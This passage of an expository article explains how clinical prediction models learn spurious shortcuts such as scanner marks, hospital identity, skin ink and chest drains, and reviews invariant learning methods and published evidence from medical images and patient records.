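# Learning representations that ignore spurious features, with evidence from clinical prediction

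## Why a model that predicts well at one hospital can fail at the next

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital records, such as a chest X-ray or laboratory results, to estimate something the doctors do not yet know, like whether the patient has pneumonia or will die within a month. A computer fits the model to the records of past patients whose diagnosis or outcome is known. Such models often predict well for new patients at the same hospital but worse, sometimes far worse, for patients at another. One reason is that a model may rely on features that were associated with the disease only where the records were collected, such as image noise from a particular scanner or the fact that doctors on one ward ordered a certain test for the patients who worried them most. Invariant representation learning is a family of training methods meant to prevent this. They try to keep the information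 whose relation to the disease is stable across hospitals and discard the rest.

### Prediction from data

Write X for the input (the image or record) and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for ill and Y = 0 for healthy. Training is a search through a large family of functions f for one whose output f(X) matches Y. The ordinary way to run the search is empirical risk minimization (ERM). The developer picks a loss ℓ, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse, and the computer looks for the f with the smallest average loss over the n training patients:

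(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If the patients come from several hospitals, ERM pools them and takes no account of who came from where.

In a neural network, f has two parts. The earlier layers turn the raw input, perhaps hundreds of thousands of pixels, into a much shorter list of numbers, the representation Φ(X). The last layer, w, computes the prediction from that list, so f(X) = w(Φ(X)). A feature can be present in the representation but have almost no influence on the prediction if the last layer gives it little weight.

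The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly. Clinical papers often also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Below 0.5, the model gives the higher score to the healthy patient more often than to the ill one.

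An environment is a source of data with its own distribution P(X, Y), such as a hospital, a scanner or a period. A spurious feature has a statistical relation to the outcome that holds in some environments but changes or vanishes in others. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by splitting the input into a core part x_c, for which P(x_c | y) is the same in training and in use, and a spurious part x_s, for which P(x_s | y) differs. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and scores well on data resembling the training data.

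### An example with three hospitals

Suppose that half the patients at each of three hospitals have pneumonia, and that an X-ray can show two cues, a lung opacity and a mark left by a portable scanner. A cue agrees with the diagnosis when it is present in an ill patient or absent in a healthy one. The opacity agrees for 75% of patients at every hospital. Hospitals A and B, which have equal numbers of patients, use the portable scanner mostly for people who turn out to be ill, so the mark agrees for 80% of patients at A and 90% at B. Hospital C uses its portable scanner mainly for routine checks, and the mark agrees for only 10% of patients. The two cues are independent given the diagnosis, so among patients with the same diagnosis, an opacity is equally likely with or without the mark.

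A developer trains on A and B together. In the pooled data the mark agrees with the diagnosis for 85% of patients. The cues conflict in a patient who has an opacity and no mark. Because of the independence, the chance of that combination is a product:

- among the ill, 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125
- among the healthy, 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125

Half of all patients are ill, so a patient with an opacity and no mark is ill with probability 0.1125 / (0.1125 + 0.2125), or about 0.35. Predicting "healthy" therefore gives the fewest errors, even though the opacity suggests illness. By symmetry, a patient with a mark and no opacity is ill with probability 0.65, so the best prediction is "ill", which again follows the mark. When the cues agree, both lead to the same prediction. The best rule on the pooled data is therefore to follow the mark and ignore the lung.

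| Rule | Hospital A | Hospital B | A and B pooled | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the mark | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Follow the opacity | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A model that outputs the pooled probabilities has an AUROC of 0.914 at the training hospitals but 0.145 at hospital C. A model that uses only the opacity has an AUROC of 0.75 at every hospital.

The numbers come from an experiment with handwritten digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). The digit's shape stands in for the opacity and its colour for the mark. A network trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) reached 87.4% accuracy in the two training environments and 17.1% in the third. The best possible accuracy on new data from the training environments is 85%, so the network had presumably memorized a few images. A network given only greyscale images reached 73.5% in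 the training environments and 73.0% in the third.

ERM would learn the same rule even with unlimited patients from A and B, because that rule is the best one for that distribution. Training at only one of the hospitals would not help either. A patient with an opacity and no mark is ill with probability 0.43 at A and 0.25 at B, so the best prediction at each hospital still follows the mark rather than the opacity.

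The usual check would not catch this problem. Developers commonly shuffle all their records, train on one part and test on the rest. Both parts come from the same pool, so the mark agrees with the label 85% of the time in each. Out of 10,000 held-out patients, the mark rule gets about 8,500 right and the opacity rule about 7,500, and a larger test set would only make the developer more confident in the wrong rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that many different rules can solve both the training data and a random test set, so such a test cannot distinguish shortcuts from the rule the developer intended. A test at a second hospital is better but can also mislead. A mark rule learned at hospital A scores 80% at A and 90% at B, because B happens to share A's habit.

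Shuffling the hospitals' data together also removes the only evidence in the training data that the mark is an unreliable predictor. Of the patients with a mark, 80% are ill at A and 90% at B, while 75% of the patients with an opacity are ill at both. A method that keeps the hospitals' data separate can detect that the rate for marks changes between hospitals and the rate for opacities does not. Invariant Risk Minimization is one attempt to use this difference.

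Domain generalization uses only such differences between training environments, with no data from the place of use. In domain adaptation, which is easier, the developer has some data from the place of use, usually without diagnoses. Unlabelled images from C would show that something has changed, because the two cues agree in 67.5% of the training patients but in only 30% of patients at C. If the developer assumes that the opacity is still right 75% of the time, then the mark's accuracy a must satisfy 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.30, which gives a = 10%, the true value. But a developer who assumed that the mark was still right 85% of the time would conclude from the same 30% that the opacity is right only 21% of the time. The developer can't tell from the images alone which cue failed, and needs outside knowledge, in this case about lungs and scanners.

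### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. A clinic in a retirement town sees older patients than the teaching hospital where the model was built, but an 80-year-old with given findings runs the same risk at both.
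- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. In a screening programme one person in ten has pneumonia instead of one in two, though pneumonia looks no different on the X-ray.
- A change in P(Y | X): the same findings go with a different probability of disease, as when one hospital adopts a broader definition of sepsis and gives the diagnosis to patients whom another would call well.

A change in how common a disease is also changes the probability that a patient with a given finding has it. If an opacity appears in 75% of patients with pneumonia and 25% of those without, a patient with an opacity has pneumonia with probability 0.75 when half the patients are ill. When one in ten is ill, Bayes' rule gives 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.225) = 0.25. The opacity has not become spurious in the sense of Barsbey and colleagues, since the disease produces it as often as before. The AUROC stays at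 0.75 because it compares ill patients with healthy ones and does not depend on the number of each. But a model trained where half the patients are ill will give probabilities that are too high where one in ten is. A developer who knows the new prevalence can correct them without retraining the model.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) divides shifts in medical images more finely, into changes in the population, in how people annotate images, in the prevalence of the disease, in how the disease appears in the body and in how the machine acquires the image. Moving a model between hospitals tends to bring several of these at once. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) reports malignant disease in 36 of 78 test cases at Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company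 iCAD. Emory's patients were younger than Duke's and iCAD's were older, and the researchers judged all five kinds of shift relevant to the drop in performance they saw.

A drop in performance at a new hospital is, on its own, weak evidence that a model relied on a spurious feature. A blurrier scanner can hide the opacity, so even a model that relies on the right feature can do worse. Kilim, Olar and colleagues (2022), in *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*, list variation in tissue and in physicians' labelling, as well as in machine settings, as ways medical images can depart from the training distribution. Even pure covariate shift can hurt performance. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, explain that fitting a model to finite data favours simple functions that work for the kinds of patients common in the training data,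 and the new patients may be different. Removing the scanner mark fixes none of these failures. It helps only if the model uses the mark and the mark's relation to the diagnosis changes.

### Which way the causation runs

Whether we can expect P(Y | X) to stay the same from one hospital to the next depends on the direction of causation between X and Y. Schölkopf and colleagues call a prediction task causal if the inputs cause the outcome, as when a model predicts lung disease from years of smoking. The task is anticausal if the outcome causes the inputs, as when a model infers pneumonia from the opacity it produces. Their central assumption is that the process turning causes into effects is independent of how often each cause occurs. They argue that this is plausible for mechanisms of nature but do not prove it.

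Under this assumption, a change in which patients arrive gives no reason to expect P(Y | X) to change in the causal case, because P(Y | X) is the mechanism. In the anticausal case, the mechanism is P(X | Y), and P(Y | X) changes whenever prevalence does, as the fall from 0.75 to 0.25 showed. The opacity was a stable predictor across A, B and C partly because the example fixed prevalence at one half. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), which reviews this line of work, many classifiers solve anticausal problems.

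In imaging, the causal direction between image and label depends on where the labels came from. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image first. Editing a photograph of the skin would not change a biopsy result for melanoma, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. Predicting a dermatologist's visual grade of "benign" or "suspicious" is causal, because the edit would change the grade. Predicting the contours that a clinician draws around a tumour is also causal. Labels taken from radiology reports are hard to classify, since the radiologist may have seen blood tests as well as the image.

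Researchers disagree somewhat over how common causal and anticausal tasks are. Schölkopf and colleagues count handwritten digits as anticausal, because the writer's intention produces the pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which one speaker says that most image labels record what an annotator saw, which makes the task causal and gives ERM a good chance of working. The other speaker agrees about annotations but gives the counterexample of an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy of the patient's tumour. This exception is a large one in medicine. Even when the labels are annotations, a model that predicts them reliably also reproduces the annotators' mistakes.

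Patient records usually mix causes and effects of disease. A small linear model from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how this can make predictions fail at another hospital. Let X₁ be an exposure with variance σ², let the severity of disease be Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², and let a laboratory value be X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1. The best coefficient for predicting Y from the exposure alone is 1 for any σ². When both variables are used, the best coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) on the exposure and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the laboratory value. These are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment with σ² = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 in one with σ² = 20. The fitted model relies almost entirely on the laboratory value, which is an effect of the disease, so its predictions are worthless if another hospital's assay gives unrelated values.

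Predicting from the exposure alone is more stable, however, but can be much less accurate. With σ² = 10, the mean squared error is 10 from the exposure alone and 0.91 from both inputs. Diagnosis relies on symptoms and images, which are effects of disease, so it can hardly exclude effects altogether. The practical task is to distinguish effects that biology determines, like the opacity, from those that depend on hospital practice, like the mark.

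Causal direction also affects whether unlabelled data can help with domain adaptation. In the causal case, where X causes Y, P(X) carries no information about P(Y | X), so Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that extra unlabelled inputs do not help. Such inputs may help in the anticausal case, where Y causes X. Castro and colleagues add that unlabelled images can still make an imperfect model more stable in a causal task.

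### Why neural networks take the easier feature

In the three-hospital example, the mark was the better cue on the training data, and any sound statistical procedure would have used it. Neural networks can also rely on a feature that is easy to learn when a more accurate one is available.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the preference by training a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, size or position. It learned position, and once the positions changed it did no better than guessing.

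Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how strongly networks prefer simple features. They call one feature simpler than another if a decision boundary with fewer straight pieces is enough to classify by it. In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck, and both the digit and the vehicle indicated the class. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Swapping the vehicles at random did not change their output, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the class correctly only 95% of the time, while the complex features always did. The networks still used the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy on test data, although the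 same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was absent. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs eliminated the bias.

Features can be easy for a network to learn for reasons other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They made one feature indicate the correct label 90% of the time and another 85%, then amplified the second 64-fold. Networks relied on the less predictive feature more than the statistically optimal classifier would, and this bias was greater in deeper networks. Linear models showed almost no such bias. In images, a difference in size was enough to make a standard network, ResNet-18, favour a larger coloured shape over a smaller, more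 predictive one. This result is discouraging for medical imaging, where a scanner's texture covers the whole X-ray and an early tumour covers very little of it, though these experiments used artificial shapes.

Part of the explanation is how fast a network learns each feature. For very wide networks under squared-error loss, the error that remains along feature i after training time t shrinks as exp(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate and λᵢ measures how strongly the network responds to that feature. A feature with ten times the λ is therefore learned in a tenth of the time. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that in linear networks, features shared by most training examples have larger λ and keep a larger influence on the output after training has finished. This is consistent with the near-absence of bias that Hermann and colleagues found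 in linear models, because they studied a shortcut that was easy to extract, while the shortcut in Lim and colleagues' work is strong because most of the data carry it.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines both influences in one condition for when a spurious feature dominates learning in a linear model whose core feature is always right. A spurious feature that agrees with the label with probability α dominates if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. At α = 0.85, the mark's rate of agreement with the label in the pooled data, the spurious feature must be more than about 1.43 times as strong as the core feature to dominate.

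Later work finds that networks can still learn the harder feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-vehicle images and finds that networks do represent the vehicle internally. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) finds that complex features keep some predictive power, and cites earlier work that recovered core features by retraining only the last layer. At least some of the problem therefore lies in how the last layer weights the features in the representation. The training procedure also matters. Barsbey and colleagues found that networks relied less on spurious features when trained with large learning rates. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, and finds that a bias towards the dominant feature helps if that feature is the intended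 one and hurts if it is spurious.

More training data can make a model rely less on spurious features, or more. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as choosing the rule p that minimizes L(p) + N·D(p), where L is the length of the rule's description in bits, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule is imperfect. A crude shortcut has a small L and a large D, so the network chooses it when N is small and switches to a better rule once N is large enough for the lower D to outweigh the greater L. In experiments on coloured digits, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The formula also implies that if a still more complicated rule can predict better by recognizing the environment and exploiting its peculiarities, enough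 data will favour that rule.

The three hospitals show both effects. At A and B the mark is simpler than the opacity and more predictive, so a model trained only on their patients would keep relying on the mark however many more were added. Adding C, with the same number of patients from each hospital, lowers the mark's overall agreement to 60%, below the opacity's 75%, and a model trained on the pooled data then follows the opacity if it cannot distinguish the hospitals. But if the images also reveal which hospital they came from, a network trained on enough of them can learn to trust the mark at A and B and reverse it at C. That rule is right for 87% of the training patients, but we cannot predict how it will perform at a fourth hospital.

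## Observational evidence from medical images

Chest X-rays reveal which hospital they came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray. It was right for 99.95% of new images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital and 95.6% of those from a group of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on pooled data from these hospitals could therefore use the hospital as a shortcut. It is harder to establish whether a given model does so, and the strength of the evidence differs a good deal between published cases. The source of the misleading cue also differs. It may be the hospital's identity combined with its rate of disease, the equipment that made the image, the way researchers assembled the dataset,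 or care the patient had already received.

### Hospital identity and prevalence

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, NIH and Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Part of the difference was probably due to the patients, since most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labeling also contributed, because the software used on Mount Sinai's reports marked a case as positive even if the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. The researchers trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

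The pooled AUROC of 0.931 overstates how well the network separates positive from negative images within either hospital. In the pooled data, about 73% of the pairs that the AUROC compares consist of a positive image from Mount Sinai and a negative one from NIH. A rule that ranks all Mount Sinai images above all NIH images orders all of these pairs correctly without any information about the lungs. It ties on the 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital, which count half, and gets the other 2% wrong, so its AUROC should be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. Within one hospital, the rule does no better than chance, and the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

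So the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 mostly reflects an inflated internal score. The pooled model still did better in Indiana than networks trained on data from Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or NIH alone (0.725).

A second experiment gives better evidence because the researchers manipulated prevalence themselves. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

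| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, new patients from both | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal prevalence, there was no gap between internal and external scores. A gap appeared when prevalence was imbalanced in either direction, and the imbalance is the likely cause because the experiment was designed to vary nothing else. The rise in the internal scores is well established. The decline in the external scores, from Indiana, is less certain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the lowest and highest scores there overlap (0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819), and the significance tests compare each model's internal score with its own external score, not the external scores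 with one another. Still, the external score falls at each step away from balance in both directions.

### Scanners and stains

Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, classifying all 6,254 test images correctly. They later learned that this was easy because the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images the archive stored with black and white inverted and with distinctive text. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of machine was somewhat predictive of the diagnosis. The study did not test whether the pneumonia model used this information.

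Tumour slides carry similar signatures. A laboratory freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin, slices it, stains it with two dyes and scans it, and each step varies between laboratories. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied six cancers in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that many pathology models use for both training and testing. A network could identify the hospital that had submitted a slide with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given the patients' clinical characteristics instead averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of the first network's accuracy. Standardizing the colours reduced the first network's score, but it stayed above 0.850. The signature can be detected even with features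 from a network trained on photographs of non-medical objects. *Biased data, biased AI* used such features to identify which of more than 140 institutions a slide came from, and was correct 70% of the time.

To find out whether models use these signatures, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours. They tested the networks with the usual random split of the slides, and with a split that kept all of a hospital's slides on the same side. The AUROC was on average 0.069 lower with the second split, though the change ranged from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Networks could predict 56 of the characteristics under the random split, but 20 of those were no longer detectable when hospitals were kept apart. The AUROC for genetic ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is about chance. It did not fall for tumour grade in head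 and neck cancer, or for the status of HER2, a receptor that guides breast cancer treatment.

One would expect this pattern if networks used the signature mainly where the tissue itself gave them little information, but the comparison cannot prove this in each case. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that if a real biological association exists at only one hospital, separating the hospitals removes it along with the shortcut. Some of the mutations were also rare enough for chance to affect the results. For ancestry, they had a further check. The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry, and networks trained under the random split more often misclassified its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry. However, there were only three such patients.

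Pathology has since moved to foundation models, which are large networks trained on many slides and then adapted to particular tasks. These models still encode which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and found that the medical centre was easier to predict from their representations than the tissue or the type of cancer. When a classifier built on them got the cancer wrong, it tended to confuse the image with images of other cancers from the same centre, which is evidence that the classifier uses the information about the centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy for all but one model.

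Kömen and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 20 models and 34 centres. According to the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), several of the models grouped images more by centre than by biology, and errors grew as the researchers deliberately tied centre to diagnosis in the training data. Models trained on more data were generally more robust (correlation 0.692), but none was fully robust. Combining stain standardization with a statistical correction of the representation did not eliminate the loss of performance. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) examined individual images instead of averages and found that the technical signature dominated in some images, even in models where biology dominated for the typical image. Models in which biology dominated more strongly also lost less performance to shortcuts.

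### Datasets assembled from separate sources

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers who wanted to detect the disease on X-rays had few positive images. Many took positives from a public repository of pictures collected from journal articles and websites, and negatives from an existing hospital archive. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this near worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), a preprint whose final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Because all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another, any systematic difference between the sources separates the two groups perfectly. The scanner mark in the three-hospital example agreed with the diagnosis 85% of the time, whereas a journal's printed arrow or a hospital's style of lettering could agree with it every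 time in these datasets.

In this situation, a method that removes all information about the source from the representation also removes everything that distinguishes COVID-19 from its absence. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this rules out a popular form of domain adaptation, which makes the representation the same for every source.

They rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images in the public repository and 112,120 negative images from NIH. In a second dataset, both groups came from the region of Valencia in Spain, but the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at a different time. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) gives a fuller version of the study, including the scores. A network trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same dataset and 0.76 on the second. A network trained on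 the second had an AUROC of 0.995 on new images from the same dataset and 0.70 on the first. Nine other network designs, including three that earlier researchers had built for COVID-19, also did much worse on external data.

The researchers tested some other possible causes of this gap. It remained when they used simpler models, and when they relabelled the Spanish images so that only those with visible signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. The relabelling addressed the concern that published images show more obvious disease than routine ones. They then tested the letters that mark the patient's left or right side on an X-ray, which differed in style between the sources. Putting the marker from a positive image on a negative one raised the network's estimate of the probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to one half. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that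 the editing itself was very unlikely to cause such a large change. The reverse swap lowered the estimate for the positive image only to about 99%, so the network must have been using other cues as well. Repeating the test on a random sample of images confirmed that the markers mattered across the dataset.

Cropping the images to the central 75% removed the known text cue but did not improve external performance, probably because many other differences between the sources remained. External performance was better when the training positives and negatives came from the same hospitals over the same period. A third dataset built this way had about a twentieth as many images as the second, yet a network trained on it scored 0.80 on the first dataset, compared with 0.70 for the network trained on the second.

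*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) identified contrast and sharpness as two differences that cropping cannot remove. Zhang and colleagues took 46,894 X-rays without any abnormal finding, divided them at random, and changed the contrast or the sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart can learn only the alteration, because neither half contains disease. They then applied these detectors to COVID-19 datasets. On COVIDx, a widely available dataset, the sharpness detector separated positives from negatives with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast detector had an AUROC of 0.81. On three datasets curated by medical professionals, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56.

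The same study compared two diagnostic models, and the one with the higher internal AUROC did worse on all three curated datasets. That model, trained on COVIDx, scored 1.00 internally and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the curated datasets. The other was trained on positive and negative images that Henry Ford Health in Detroit had collected at the same hospitals over the same months. It scored 0.78 internally and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the curated datasets.

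An external test set is not a complete safeguard either, because it can contain the same shortcut. In both of DeGrave and colleagues' main datasets, men made up a larger share of the positives than of the negatives, and the patients' position in the image differed consistently between the two groups. Networks could recognize the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam with AUROCs of about 0.95 or higher, even on external images. Some of the 0.76 may therefore come from recognizing sex or position. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. They inferred this from the drop in performance at the new source, and did not measure how much of the remaining performance was due to shortcuts.

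### Marks of care already given

Doctors may mark the skin around a suspected melanoma with violet ink before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this ink affects a network already on the European market as a medical device. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles, before and after marking them. With ink, the number of moles the network wrongly flagged as melanoma rose from 17 to 58, and the number of melanomas it detected rose from 22 to 23. Its AUROC fell from 0.969 to 0.922.

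Each lesion served as its own control, so differences between patients cannot explain the result. This makes the study one of the clearest demonstrations that a medical network responded to something other than disease. The study suggests that the network learned this response because marked lesions in the training data were mostly melanomas, but it did not check. Cropping the marked photographs to the lesion reduced the false alarms to 3, fewer than in the unmarked photographs, so the crop must have helped in some way besides removing the ink.

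Chest drains are a more serious case. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the common treatment is a tube that lets the air out. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined an existing network trained on ChestX-ray14, the public NIH dataset. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The patients without a drain most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

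Unlike the ink experiment, this comparison involves different patients. Those with drains may have had more obvious disease, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected their labels to be more reliable, so the difference of 0.17 does not measure the drain's effect. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds support, since its models were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, even in patients without the disease. Pneumothorax can also be detected without the cue. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded all images with drains and still reported AUROCs above 0.94, though on different data. Treated patients in ChestX-ray14 remain a concern for new systems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, repeats its main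 result on a second dataset partly for this reason.

Unlike the other cues, the drain may be as stably associated with pneumothorax from one hospital to the next as any real sign of the disease, because doctors at most hospitals treat pneumothorax with drains. Zech and colleagues warn that models which exploit common medical practice may generalize well but still be of little clinical use. An invariant learning method that looks for relations that hold at every hospital would have no basis for discarding the drain. To expose this reliance on the drain, a developer would have to define patients before and after treatment as separate environments, which requires already knowing about the problem.

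### What heat maps can show

Many of these studies used heat maps, also called saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the network's output. These maps help researchers decide what to test. They highlighted the ink in the skin study and the side markers in the COVID-19 study, and changing the images then showed that each cue affected the output.

Without such a test, a heat map is weak evidence, because it shows where the network is sensitive but not what property of that place matters. A network that relies on contrast or sharpness may still produce a map that highlights the lungs, since these are properties of the lungs' image too. Other cues are spread so widely that no location stands out. When Zech and colleagues divided X-rays into 49 squares, on average about 36 of the squares were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. DeGrave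 makes the same point about sex and the direction of the beam. Networks can also recognize a patient's race from medical images, and researchers have not been able to find out how.

Another weakness is how researchers choose maps. Several of the early COVID-19 papers published heat maps of only one to three X-rays and reported no sign of shortcuts, although their training data had the same flaw as the data DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt. DeGrave and colleagues recommend examining maps across a whole dataset or a proper sample of it, but found this very laborious. Maps also require a trained network, so developers cannot use them to find problems in a dataset in advance, as they can with the detectors of Zhang and colleagues.

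Subgroup checks are limited in a different way, because they require someone to have recorded the relevant attribute. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that hospital records often omit the properties of the image signal that cause failures.

### Other explanations and selective reporting

A model's score can fall even when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a COVID-19 model whose AUROC was 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, whose images were collected over a longer period. A change of hospital also does not always lower the score. Zech and colleagues' single-hospital models did not score significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospitals where they were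 trained, although with 39 positive images only a large difference would have been detectable. They add that an external score can be higher than the internal one, for instance if the external images are clear examples with careful labels.

We can't tell from this evidence how common shortcuts are. A striking failure is easier to publish than a model that works as intended, and researchers looking for shortcuts tend to choose datasets where they suspect them. The surveys of pathology foundation models are less subject to these biases because they test many models on the same images, but the researchers still chose tasks in which hospitals were known to differ.

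Some networks do perform well at hospitals they weren't trained on. In *Generalization of vision pre-trained models for histopathology*, Sikaroudi, Hosseini and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognize tumour tissue on slides from four hospitals and tested them on a fifth, leaving out each hospital in turn. Accuracy at the left-out hospital averaged about 88% for networks that started from random weights and 97–98% for those first trained on a large collection of tumour slides. But the researchers had sampled equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each slide, so the hospital gave no information about whether a patch contained tumour. The Henry Ford model, whose score held up on three external datasets, was also trained on positives and negatives from the same source. These results are consistent with the balanced row in Zech and colleagues' experiment, where a network could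 identify the hospital but this did not improve its predictions.

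## Observational evidence from patient records

Medical images mainly show the patient's body, with occasional traces of what doctors did, such as a chest drain or surgical ink. Patient records contain far more of these traces. A potassium level appears only if someone ordered the test, and an antibiotic only if a doctor suspected an infection. The amount of data also reflects how ill the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones. A model trained on records can therefore predict an outcome partly from what the doctors already believed.

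### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a method that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

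The rule described the data correctly. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. But the project's goal was to identify patients who would be safe at home, and the records mostly showed how asthmatic patients did in intensive care.

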